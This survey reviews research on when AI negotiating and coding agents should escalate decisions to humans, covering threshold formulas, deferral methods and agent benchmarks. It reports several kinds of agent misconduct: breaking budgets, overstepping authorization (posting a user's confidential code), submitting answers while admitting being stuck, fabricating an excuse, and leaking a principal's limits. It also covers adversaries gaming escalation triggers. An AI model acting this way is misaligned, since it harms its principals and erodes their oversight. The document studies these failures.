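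Still, code can enforce a cap without any estimate of confidence. This matters most for large deals. To apply a threshold of 0.996, the company has to know whether its software errs once in 200 deals or once in 300, and it would need the outcomes of thousands of similar deals to find out. Yu and colleagues had this problem. They treated missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as a review, so their software had to refer any day it had labelled safe if the chance of error was above 1%. They had only 1,195 days of data from which to learn such small risks. Their model, which combined six kinds of warning signal, ranked likely errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but using it led to higher losses, at 0.567 per day against 0.416 for Chow's rule. For a company's largest contracts, always asking a person is probably safer than relying on the third decimal place of a confidence score.

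### Comparing the software with the reviewer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. In practice, a purchasing manager may know that a supplier is about to lose its main engineer but be worse than the software at calculating the cost of a payment schedule. Learning-to-defer methods account for these differences. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) assign each case to the machine or the expert, whichever has the lower expected loss, with any charge for the expert's time included in the expert's loss.

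For an order that could lose $400, a $40 review is worthwhile only if the manager is at least 10 points more likely than the software to be right. Suppose the software is 80% sure that a price is fair and the manager would be right 75% of the time. Chow's rule with a fixed cost of $40 would send the case to the manager, even though the manager is more likely to be wrong. If the software is 85% sure that the supplier can deliver and the manager would be right 99% of the time, asking reduces the expected loss by $56, which is more than the $40 cost of the review.

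Mozannar and Sontag jointly train the machine's predictions and its decisions to defer to an expert. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and, in training, give credit for deferring whenever the expert got that case right. The machine can then focus its learning on cases where the expert is weak. In their example, the expert classifies one of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple classifier trained on both groups does badly on both, while one trained together with the deferral rule can defer on the expert's group and learn to classify the other.

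Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that this specialisation leaves the machine weakest on the cases it was supposed to pass on, so the system does badly if the experts become unavailable. They therefore train the two parts separately, which seems the better choice for a negotiator whose manager may be away when a quote expires. A company also needs a record of its managers' past decisions, and whether they were right, before it can estimate anyone's accuracy case by case. Until it has that record, Chow's rule with a rough allowance for reviewer error is a sensible starting point. In the river study, two learning-to-defer methods cost 1.048 and 1.310 per day, more than twice as much as Chow's rule, although Yu and colleagues kept the predictor fixed and so removed the benefit of joint training.

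### When reviewers have limited time

If the manager has time for only a few reviews, the software should send the cases with the largest expected saving, (1 − p)L − c. Yu and colleagues prove that this minimises the total cost, and that each additional review is worth less than the one before. Suppose a review costs $40, and the software has an order that could lose $400, at 80% confidence, and a contract that could lose $10,000, at 98% confidence. Reviewing the order saves an expected $80 − $40 = $40, while reviewing the contract saves an expected $200 − $40 = $160. If the manager has time for only one review, it should be the contract, even though the software is more confident about it.

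Alves and colleagues extend this to a team in which each person has a daily limit and different strengths. Their system collects a batch of cases and finds the best overall assignment. In tests on applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Batching suits a fraud department better than a negotiation, where offers arrive one at a time and some expire before a batch is full.

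*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) covers cases that arrive one by one and wait in a queue. It replaces c in Chow's rule with the cost of the review plus the cost of the additional waiting that escalation causes, including for later cases. Suppose three orders are already waiting, the manager clears one a day, and each day of waiting costs $10. Escalating a new order then costs at least $70 ($40 for the review and $30 for the wait), so its threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.825. The software therefore decides more cases alone as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the paper's model has to accept its own answer. Negotiating software could instead refuse the offer or ask the supplier for more time, which would usually be safer than accepting a deal without review.

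Saketos and colleagues' system also has to learn how reliable its confidence is, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If it relied on its average accuracy so far, a few lucky results could make it stop asking, and there would be no further reviews to correct the overestimate. They therefore use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy that rises as reviews accumulate, so the system asks more at the start.

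They tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions, with a simulated queue and experts who were always right. Taking the language model's confidence at face value worked fairly well for mathematics. On the medical questions, where confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy, it led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. Companies that negotiate are especially vulnerable to this mistake, because suppliers have no reason to complain when they are overpaid.

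### When to ask during a long negotiation

A negotiation can last many rounds, and the software could ask the manager for a decision in any of them. If it asks early, the manager may spend time on a problem that the next message would have solved, but if it waits, it may concede too much before it asks.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a similar choice in which a small language model can hand its task to a stronger model, not to a person. While the small model works, a separate estimate of its chance of success, p, goes up or down with signs such as how uncertain it is about the next word. Shaikh calls the method Bayesian self-escalation because each new sign updates the estimate by Bayes' rule. A simple version compares asking now with finishing alone, and asks when

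p < a − c/L + nk/L

Here, a is the helper's accuracy, n is the number of steps left, and k is the cost of each step. Without the last term, this is the earlier rule for a fallible reviewer. The last term raises the threshold because finishing alone also has a cost.

The simple version leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. Shaikh's better rule includes that option by working backwards from the last step, using the best choice at each step to find the best choice at the step before. This produces a separate threshold for each step.

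In Shaikh's simulation of 40,000 tasks, the small model was right 60% of the time and the helper 90%. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for asking and 0.002 for each of the 40 steps. The simple rule started with a threshold of 0.828, well above the small model's 60%, so it handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step. The better rule kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75. It therefore handed over only nearly hopeless tasks early and otherwise waited until just before committing to an answer. It handed over 40% of tasks in total and got 96.0% right, while the simple rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. But a single threshold tuned for the simulation got 95.8% right with the same amount of computing, so most of the benefit came from not asking too early.

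Shaikh also tried the method on 257 programming tasks with two real models. The small one solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7%. A system that always let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over generated about 40% more text to solve 75%. This comparison counts text from both models equally, although the larger one costs more to run, so it doesn't measure the saving in money. The results support two of Shaikh's three advance predictions: that the method would beat deciding afterwards, and that the estimate of success would improve as the work went on. Shaikh did not use real models to test the third, about the effect of poor calibration, or the thresholds that change from step to step. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that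 the small one got wrong, so a helper's average accuracy can be misleading about hard cases.

Waiting until the last moment works in the simulation because each step carries almost no penalty. In bargaining, waiting does more harm if the software makes concessions each round. Suppose each further round costs the spare-parts buyer $20 in concessions that the manager could avoid by taking over, and five rounds remain. With a 95% accurate manager, the simple rule gives a threshold of 0.85 + 100/400 = 1.10, so the software should ask at once, however confident it is. The software can wait if its next message only asks the supplier a question.

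Researchers on automated negotiation have studied the related problem of when to interrupt users to find out what they want. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, say the software should ask only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden on the user. In their example, Alice's software can offer a neighbour a safe deal, battery capacity now, whose value to her is known, or a later deal, energy in 15 minutes, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The software could ask her whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. If the safe deal is worth 0.6, the question is useless, because the later deal is worth more on average whatever she answers (0.875 after a yes, 0.625 after a no), and the software would offer it first anyway. If the safe deal is worth 0.7, a "no" would lead the software to offer the safe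 deal first instead. With an 80% chance that the neighbour accepts each offer, the question is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.625) = 0.024. By the same reasoning, asking for approval from a manager who approves everything adds nothing, however little effort the review takes.

Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, let the software choose in every round between asking, making an offer and walking away. Their rule favours questions about uncertain offers. If one offer is worth between 0 and 1 to the user and another between 0.4 and 0.6, both average 0.5, but the software should ask about the first because the answer might reveal an excellent deal. In simulated negotiations, this rule did better than other ways of choosing questions. But their software cannot accept an offer whose value it has not checked with the user, so the paper does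 not address the central question here of when software can safely accept without asking.

### What the formulas assume

All of these rules need a figure for the loss from a wrong decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat costs as known and fixed, while real ones may be uncertain or depend on the case. If the company knows only that a bad order loses it between $200 and $800, the threshold for a $40 review could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. If nobody has estimated the cost of a contract clause, the rules can't produce a threshold, and it is safer to escalate the clause because it is unfamiliar.

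They also need calibrated confidence, and how well language models meet that condition has to be measured. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. Calibration on average is not enough. Software that reports 90% confidence for every order, and is right on 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the manager choose which orders to check. Confident errors are the worst kind; when Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the system asked for help less often.

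Confidence is even less reliable in unfamiliar cases. Yu and colleagues' software treats any day that looks unlike its training data as having at least a 50% chance of error. When they moved it to ten other river stations, this rule sent every day's case to an expert. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, assuming the expert was always available and never wrong. An automated negotiator could likewise refer every contract of a new kind to its managers until it has a track record with that kind, if they have the time.

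Finally, the formulas assume that the rule does not change the cases. But a supplier that knows the review limit can put its worst terms in contracts just under it, and those contracts would then be riskier than the company's past record suggests.

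## How often do language-model agents fail to ask?

Setting a threshold of 0.90 achieves little if the software does not follow it. A language-model agent has a threshold even if nobody has set one, because at some level of confidence it stops asking and acts alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose two theorems appear in the previous section, also measured that level for eight models, in an experiment that did not involve bargaining.

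The cases came from large records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept a booking, whether lenders approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films viewers rated higher. Each model first predicted what the people had decided, then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most cases came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hints varied, so the experiment could measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy level at which it escalated half the time.

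These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that the line fitted to the model's choices predicts it would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. Neither a model's maker nor its size predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini, while the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, with a threshold of 81% against 56%.

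For the spare-parts buyer, whose threshold should be 0.90, GPT-5-nano's threshold happens to be about right. GPT-5-mini would accept an order at 60% confidence, taking on an expected loss of $160 to save a $40 review. Switching from one model to the other would therefore change a company's escalation policy even if all its settings stayed the same.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the hint and measuring how often the model escalated. If it escalated as often as it had when the hint gave its accuracy as 90%, they inferred that its own estimate was 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The measure is indirect, since anything else that made a model escalate less without the hint would also look like overconfidence. But the errors were large. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy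 was 80% on average, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

### What helps a model follow the rule

Telling a model how bad mistakes are helps it decide when to escalate, if it can also reason before deciding. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. Under that rule, a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its answer. They counted how often each model's choice matched the rule.

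| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not improve Qwen's decisions because it made the model both more accurate and more likely to act. Using both measures together costs little, so a company has little reason not to. Still, the better model, at 87.1% correct, got about one decision in eight wrong on a problem that amounts to comparing the accuracy in the hint with 75%.

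Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, almost eliminated these errors. The examples showed the model how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B was right in nearly 100% of cases, even on the film ratings, which the training examples did not include.

Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then calculated correctly from it. The 84% score overstates its ability, because at very high or low cost ratios the right choice is the same for almost any plausible accuracy. At a ratio of 4, where the accuracy figure matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

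An automated negotiator is usually in the position of the model without the hint, because a supplier's draft doesn't state how often the software reads such clauses correctly. A company would have to supply that figure from its own records, by type of clause. Until it has those records, the fine-tuned model's arithmetic has no reliable input.

### Noticing that something is missing

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked the model every time whether to act or escalate. A working agent gets no such reminder and has to notice mid-task that it lacks something only a person can supply.

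*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents ask for information they need. It used 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, with three to five gaps planted in each, for a total of 1,131. Of these gaps, 42% were missing facts, as when a task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person supplied the missing information only if the question concerned a planted gap. Most gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database and 11% when it didn't.

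The main score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that concerned a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent cannot raise this score by asking about everything. If it asked 50 questions and only four were relevant, each finding one of five gaps, it would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and would score only 14.5%.

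| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Software repairs* | | | | | |
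| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The sharp drop in solved tasks exaggerates how often the agents failed to ask, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent finds each gap with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it finds all four in a four-gap task only 14% of the time. Recall, the share of gaps an agent asks about, is a better measure of missed escalations. It was still poor, as the models failed to ask about 39% to 86% of the gaps. Around half of the questions they did ask were unnecessary.

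The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected a gap and built on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad, poorly aimed questions about the databases. Claude Opus 4.6 often detected the problem, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues class as failures of alignment, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A separate program that read the reasoning could use such an admission as a trigger for escalation, but it would miss any gap that the model hadn't noticed.

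Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good behaviour. Each question about a real gap added 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1, and a final bonus depended on the share of gaps found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking raises the expected score when the probability q that the question is relevant satisfies 0.3q > 0.1(1 − q), or q > 25%. A company with busier reviewers would want a higher penalty. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software repairs, and vice versa. Each test used only 30 tasks, but the transfer suggests that the model had learned something more general than what to ask about databases.

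Newer models ask somewhat more, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who left some of their requirements unstated. On requests for information, where most of these omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. Every other model asked in less than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% something the user had already said. The answers did not always help. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024.

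An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. On tasks that changed something, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked in 78% of cases when the user had requested a review first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. Giving agents a way to ask also helps. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with obstacles that they could not overcome, and some models kept trying until they ran out of steps. Giving these models a tool for handing the task to a person reduced how often this happened by 37 to 73 percentage points, but with some risk that they would hand over faults they could have fixed. A buyer's software should therefore have a command for escalating and instructions on when to use it, although it will still miss matters that the instructions do not mention.

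### Three kinds of miss

A negotiating agent can fail to ask in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. Any of these failures could happen with the maintenance buyer from the first section.

| Miss | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken limit | The software accepts $62,000 when its limit is $60,000 | Code outside the model that compares the two numbers |
| Poor deal inside the limit | It pays $60,000 to a supplier that would have taken $58,000 | No limit; only a comparison with what the deal could have been |
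| Unrecognised matter | It accepts $59,500 with a clause that allows a price rise halfway through the year | A person or program that identifies the clause as needing approval |

Bargaining experiments provide good evidence of how often agents break their limits and fairly good evidence of how often they make poor deals. They provide almost no evidence about matters that agents fail to recognise, so the evidence for those comes from office and coding tasks. The bargaining agents also had no way to consult their principals, so the experiments count only bad deals, and we can only infer whether the same agents would have asked if given the chance.

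### Broken limits

*The Automated but Risky Game* had nine models haggle in every pairing over 50 vehicles, electronic devices and properties. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price, and could accept, reject or keep talking. Its instructions were to reject any deal over budget. It nevertheless broke the budget in between 0.36% and 11.76% of cases, depending on the model:

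| Buyer's model | Budget broken |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

Models broke their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price, including cases where it was below the seller's cost and the only right outcome was no deal. Sellers made the matching mistake and sold below wholesale in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases. The strongest negotiator overall, OpenAI's o3, broke its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

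All nine models are now old, and several were old when the study appeared in June 2025. Liang and Xu tested newer ones, with instructions to reject any contract that lost them money. The first section reported that the stronger models almost never agreed to loss-making contracts. That result covers GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max negotiating with copies of themselves. In 1,440 negotiations between these three, a party accepted a loss only three times, and the seller was Qwen3-Max each time.

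The older models in that study included GPT-4o-mini, the buyer that exceeded its budget least often in *The Automated but Risky Game*. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, it accepted a loss-making contract 36.2% of the time. The likeliest explanation is that a budget is a number in the prompt that the model only has to compare with the price, whereas Liang and Xu's buyer had to work out its expected profit from uncertain demand to tell whether a contract lost money. Most of the errors were buyers paying more than the goods would bring in. A model that rarely exceeds a stated budget may therefore still break a limit it has to calculate.

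The newest models do even better on simple limits. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers with small sums of real money. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 and made no payment or budget errors. Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the models ran. The agents chose among sellers' quotes and did not haggle. With no errors in 80 tasks, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Even at GPT-4o-mini's rate of 0.36%, a company that runs 2,000 negotiations at once would have about seven broken limits.

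A program outside the model can block offers that break the model's limits, so these violations are not hard to prevent. Companies should keep that check even for models that have never failed it.

### Poor deals inside the limit

A sale can respect both sides' limits and still give one side a poor price. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale in which the buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. Human pairs typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. When two copies of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini negotiated, the typical price was $225,000, which is $5,000 less for the seller. Sellers running on several of the models had revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. A check on the seller's authority limit would not have flagged a sale at $225,000.

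These were small models from a single company. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found a readiness to concede. In its experiment, 216 people and, separately, two older language models traded coloured chips in groups of three. In the middle version of the game, the language models gained up to 62% of the maximum and the people 59%. The models made generous offers, which the other models mostly accepted, while people held out for fairer splits and met more refusals. The experiment did not mix people and models, so it does not show what happens when only one side is generous.

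Giving a model its authority limit can lead to a worse deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results. Some models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget, though the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not. This is a reason to keep the authority limit in the outside program and give the model a lower target. The maintenance buyer's model could be given a $57,000 target but not the company's $60,000 limit, so it could not reveal that limit to the seller.

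Other agents made the opposite mistake and kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to this when its budget was low. Such deadlocks are easier to catch than early settlements because code can count rounds and escalate after, say, ten, whereas a quick agreement looks like success.

Stronger models do not remove the problem. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the agents missed 4.56% of the value the two parties could have created. Loss-making contracts accounted for 0.56 percentage points of this and failed talks for 1.11. The remaining 2.89 points came from deals that were profitable for both sides but had the wrong quantity or other poor terms. The division of the gains also varied widely among the strongest models. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer took 38% of the gains with GPT-5.2,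 54% with Gemini-3-Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. A seller left with 9% still makes a profit, so a rule against losses would not have triggered an escalation.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 13 models negotiating with a simulated counterparty whose reservation price the evaluator knows. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the available gain they secured. Measuring that share requires knowing the other side's limit, which a real buyer seldom learns.

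Some bad purchases that fall within a budget can be stopped by a rule other than a spending cap. In Chen and colleagues' tests, sellers sometimes asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A program that compares each request with earlier receipts would have stopped every repeat payment. Refusing did not always save money, though. In one example, Sonnet paid the repeat charge of a tenth of a cent and failed the task, while Opus refused, bought the same sheet elsewhere for one cent and passed.

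### Would the principal notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on whether staff can recognise a poor deal when their company cannot measure one. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for under ten minutes each, about which belongings they would sell and what they would like to buy. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the employees or getting their approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees afterwards exchanged the goods.

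Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the run that counted and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the average about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

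The participants hardly noticed the difference, rating the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. After seeing the results, 17 of them preferred what Opus had done and 11 preferred what Haiku had done, a split that chance could easily produce. Nobody carried out Haiku's deals, and the participants' judgements might have been sharper if they had had to live with the results. They were also colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

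Having a person review a $20 sale to recover $2.68 would cost more than it saved, so these losses do not mean that the agents should have asked about every sale. But the same 13% loss on a $60,000 contract would cost the seller about $8,000, and a $40 review would be worthwhile if the reviewer could recognize the loss. The fairness ratings suggest that a reviewer without a rival quote for comparison will not recognize it.

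Anthropic says the lack of sign-off was a feature of the experiment and "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed". The result only partly supports that caution, because approval before each sale would have caught an unwanted purchase but probably not a low price.

### Matters the model does not recognise

The hardest failures to study are those in which the agent doesn't recognise that it should ask, because researchers have to decide in advance what it should have asked about. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* by collecting 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's confidential code there under the user's name. The researchers turned the cases into 286 test tasks in ten fields,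 including finance, law and online shopping. In each task, the agent could do the job properly or overstep, and it could contact a simulated principal who would answer questions and refuse improper requests.

Four models, at two levels of reasoning and in three software set-ups, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5% of runs and the worst, which used GLM 5.3, in 26.6%. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results, by contrast, reasoning combined with stated costs helped a great deal. The reason may be that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it has been given but does not help it recognise when a rule is relevant, though Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test this.

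Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. If these two groups cover all the runs, agents consulted the principal in about a third of them. These figures don't prove that asking reduced overstepping, because agents may be more likely to ask on tasks where the boundary is clear and they would have behaved well anyway. The 14.0% rate is still high for agents that had consulted the person who could have refused permission, but many had presumably asked about something else.

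Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its authority but that offered a tempting shortcut outside it. Nobody in these tasks was trying to mislead the agent. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding the agent's authority, so agents that overstepped usually did so on tasks that could be completed without overstepping.

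No comparable figure exists for bargaining, where an agent might need to ask about a promise of exclusivity, a change in who bears the risk of late delivery, or the mid-year price rise. The closest evidence is two anecdotes from Project Deal. One agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. It had made this up, and Anthropic cites such fabrications as a risk of running a system like this without further safeguards. Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The price was within his budget, and asking him one question would have prevented the purchase.

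## What changes when the other side can influence the trigger?

In most of the tests described so far, nobody was trying to get past the check. Software that correctly judges 95% of ordinary orders may do much worse on orders that a supplier has written to pass the check.

How a supplier can gain depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a price, the supplier can keep the price just inside the limit and make its profit elsewhere, as with the $59,500 contract and its mid-year price rise. It may be able to work out the limit from which of its past offers went through at once and which took a day. If the trigger is a need for approval, the supplier gains if the software treats the deal as approved, whether or not anyone approved it. The safety of a limit that a manager can raise therefore depends on what the software accepts as evidence that the manager raised it.

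A supplier can also gain by causing too many reviews. People who face a constant stream of requests may stop reading them. Some threshold rules make this worse. Under the queueing rule from the section on thresholds, three waiting orders lowered the threshold for a new order from 0.90 to 0.825, so a supplier whose own doubtful orders fill the queue would get easier treatment for the next one. A company can avoid this by giving each supplier a separate queue and having the software refuse new orders when that queue is full.

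Outside bargaining, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed that slightly altered inputs can send cases to the wrong decision-maker or send too many to one (*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*). They also trained a defence that performed well in their tests.

### When having to ask is an advantage

The need for approval can also work against the supplier. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), argued that a negotiator who cannot concede may get better terms than one who can. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more". If the seller knows that the agent cannot exceed this limit and that the directors cannot meet again for several months, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller has already committed to accepting no less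 than $19,000, because then neither side can concede.

Suppose the maintenance buyer's software could pay at most $58,500, nobody could change that limit before the old contract ran out, and the supplier knew it. The supplier makes money on anything above $58,000, so it would do best to accept $58,500. The company would pay $3,500 less than the $62,000 quote because its software lacked the authority to agree to more.

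But the company would have to be lucky or well informed to choose $58,500. If the supplier's lowest price had been $59,000, the same limit would have ended the talks and sent the company to the rival at $65,000. Suppose the company knows only that the supplier's lowest price is equally likely to be anything from $55,000 to $65,000. The best firm limit is then $60,000. The supplier accepts it half the time, saving the company $5,000 against the rival's quote, so the average saving is $2,500. Software that bargained freely and always split the difference would also save $2,500 on average, without losing half the deals. If the company knows the lowest price is between $57,000 and $59,000, a firm limit of $59,000 always succeeds and saves $6,000, compared with an average of $3,500 from splitting the difference. A firm limit is therefore most useful to a company that knows its supplier's costs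 fairly well, or whose software would otherwise bargain badly.

An escalation route weakens the tactic. Schelling's agent wins because the directors cannot meet, but if a manager can approve a higher price within the hour, the supplier has good reason to refuse $58,500 and wait. Schelling describes a similar weakness in a buyer who bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. The seller is then negotiating with someone else, which helps the buyer only if that person is harder to reach or less willing to concede. A supplier that has seen the buyer make an exception to one limit will also doubt the next.

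A company could keep some of the advantage by being firm about price and flexible about everything else. Its software would escalate an unusual clause or a suspected deception at once, but hold requests for more money until a monthly review that the supplier knows about. The company would sometimes lose a worthwhile deal, such as the $62,000 contract if the supplier really could not go lower.

Political scientists have studied the same question in treaty negotiations, where a legislature must ratify what the negotiators agree. Their models produced mixed results, because a demanding legislature rules out good deals as well as bad ones. Humphreys argues in *Strategic Ratification* that many of these models treat the ratifier as too passive. In his model, the ratifier can reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, and needing its approval then helps negotiators in most cases where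 delay hurts everyone. Needing approval helps more when the ratifier and its negotiator disagree about the matters in dispute. For a company, that would mean a reviewer who is tougher on price than the software. But the effect disappears when each player cares only about its own share, so the model is a weak guide to plain haggling over money.

Laboratory evidence suggests that limited authority also has a drawback. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter (2000) reports that bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents did it than when the principals dealt with each other directly. For software, Liang and Xu suggest that automatic profit checks and caps on the number of rounds could act as credible commitments. Nobody has yet tested this in a company with real approval procedures.

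### What disclosing the limit does

Schelling's tactic works only if the other side can see the limit. His buyer reveals a limit that he cannot change and that is far below what the house is worth to him. This is consistent with the earlier criticism of software that reveals its limit, because that limit is the software's reservation price, which shows the other side how much it can get.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the cost of the second kind of disclosure by having 17 language models act for people in refund disputes, bill negotiations and second-hand sales. An agent could accept a good enough offer on its own, had to ask its principal about a middling one, and had to refuse anything worse than the reservation price. The counterparty followed a script. Once an agent revealed its reservation price, the counterparty offered exactly that price and did not change its offer.

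A simple rule-based agent that kept its reservation price secret secured 70% of the available gain. Adding one sentence that stated the price cut its share to zero. The language models revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one billing dispute, the company offered a credit of $140. The agent replied that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint over any credit below $145, and it got $145.

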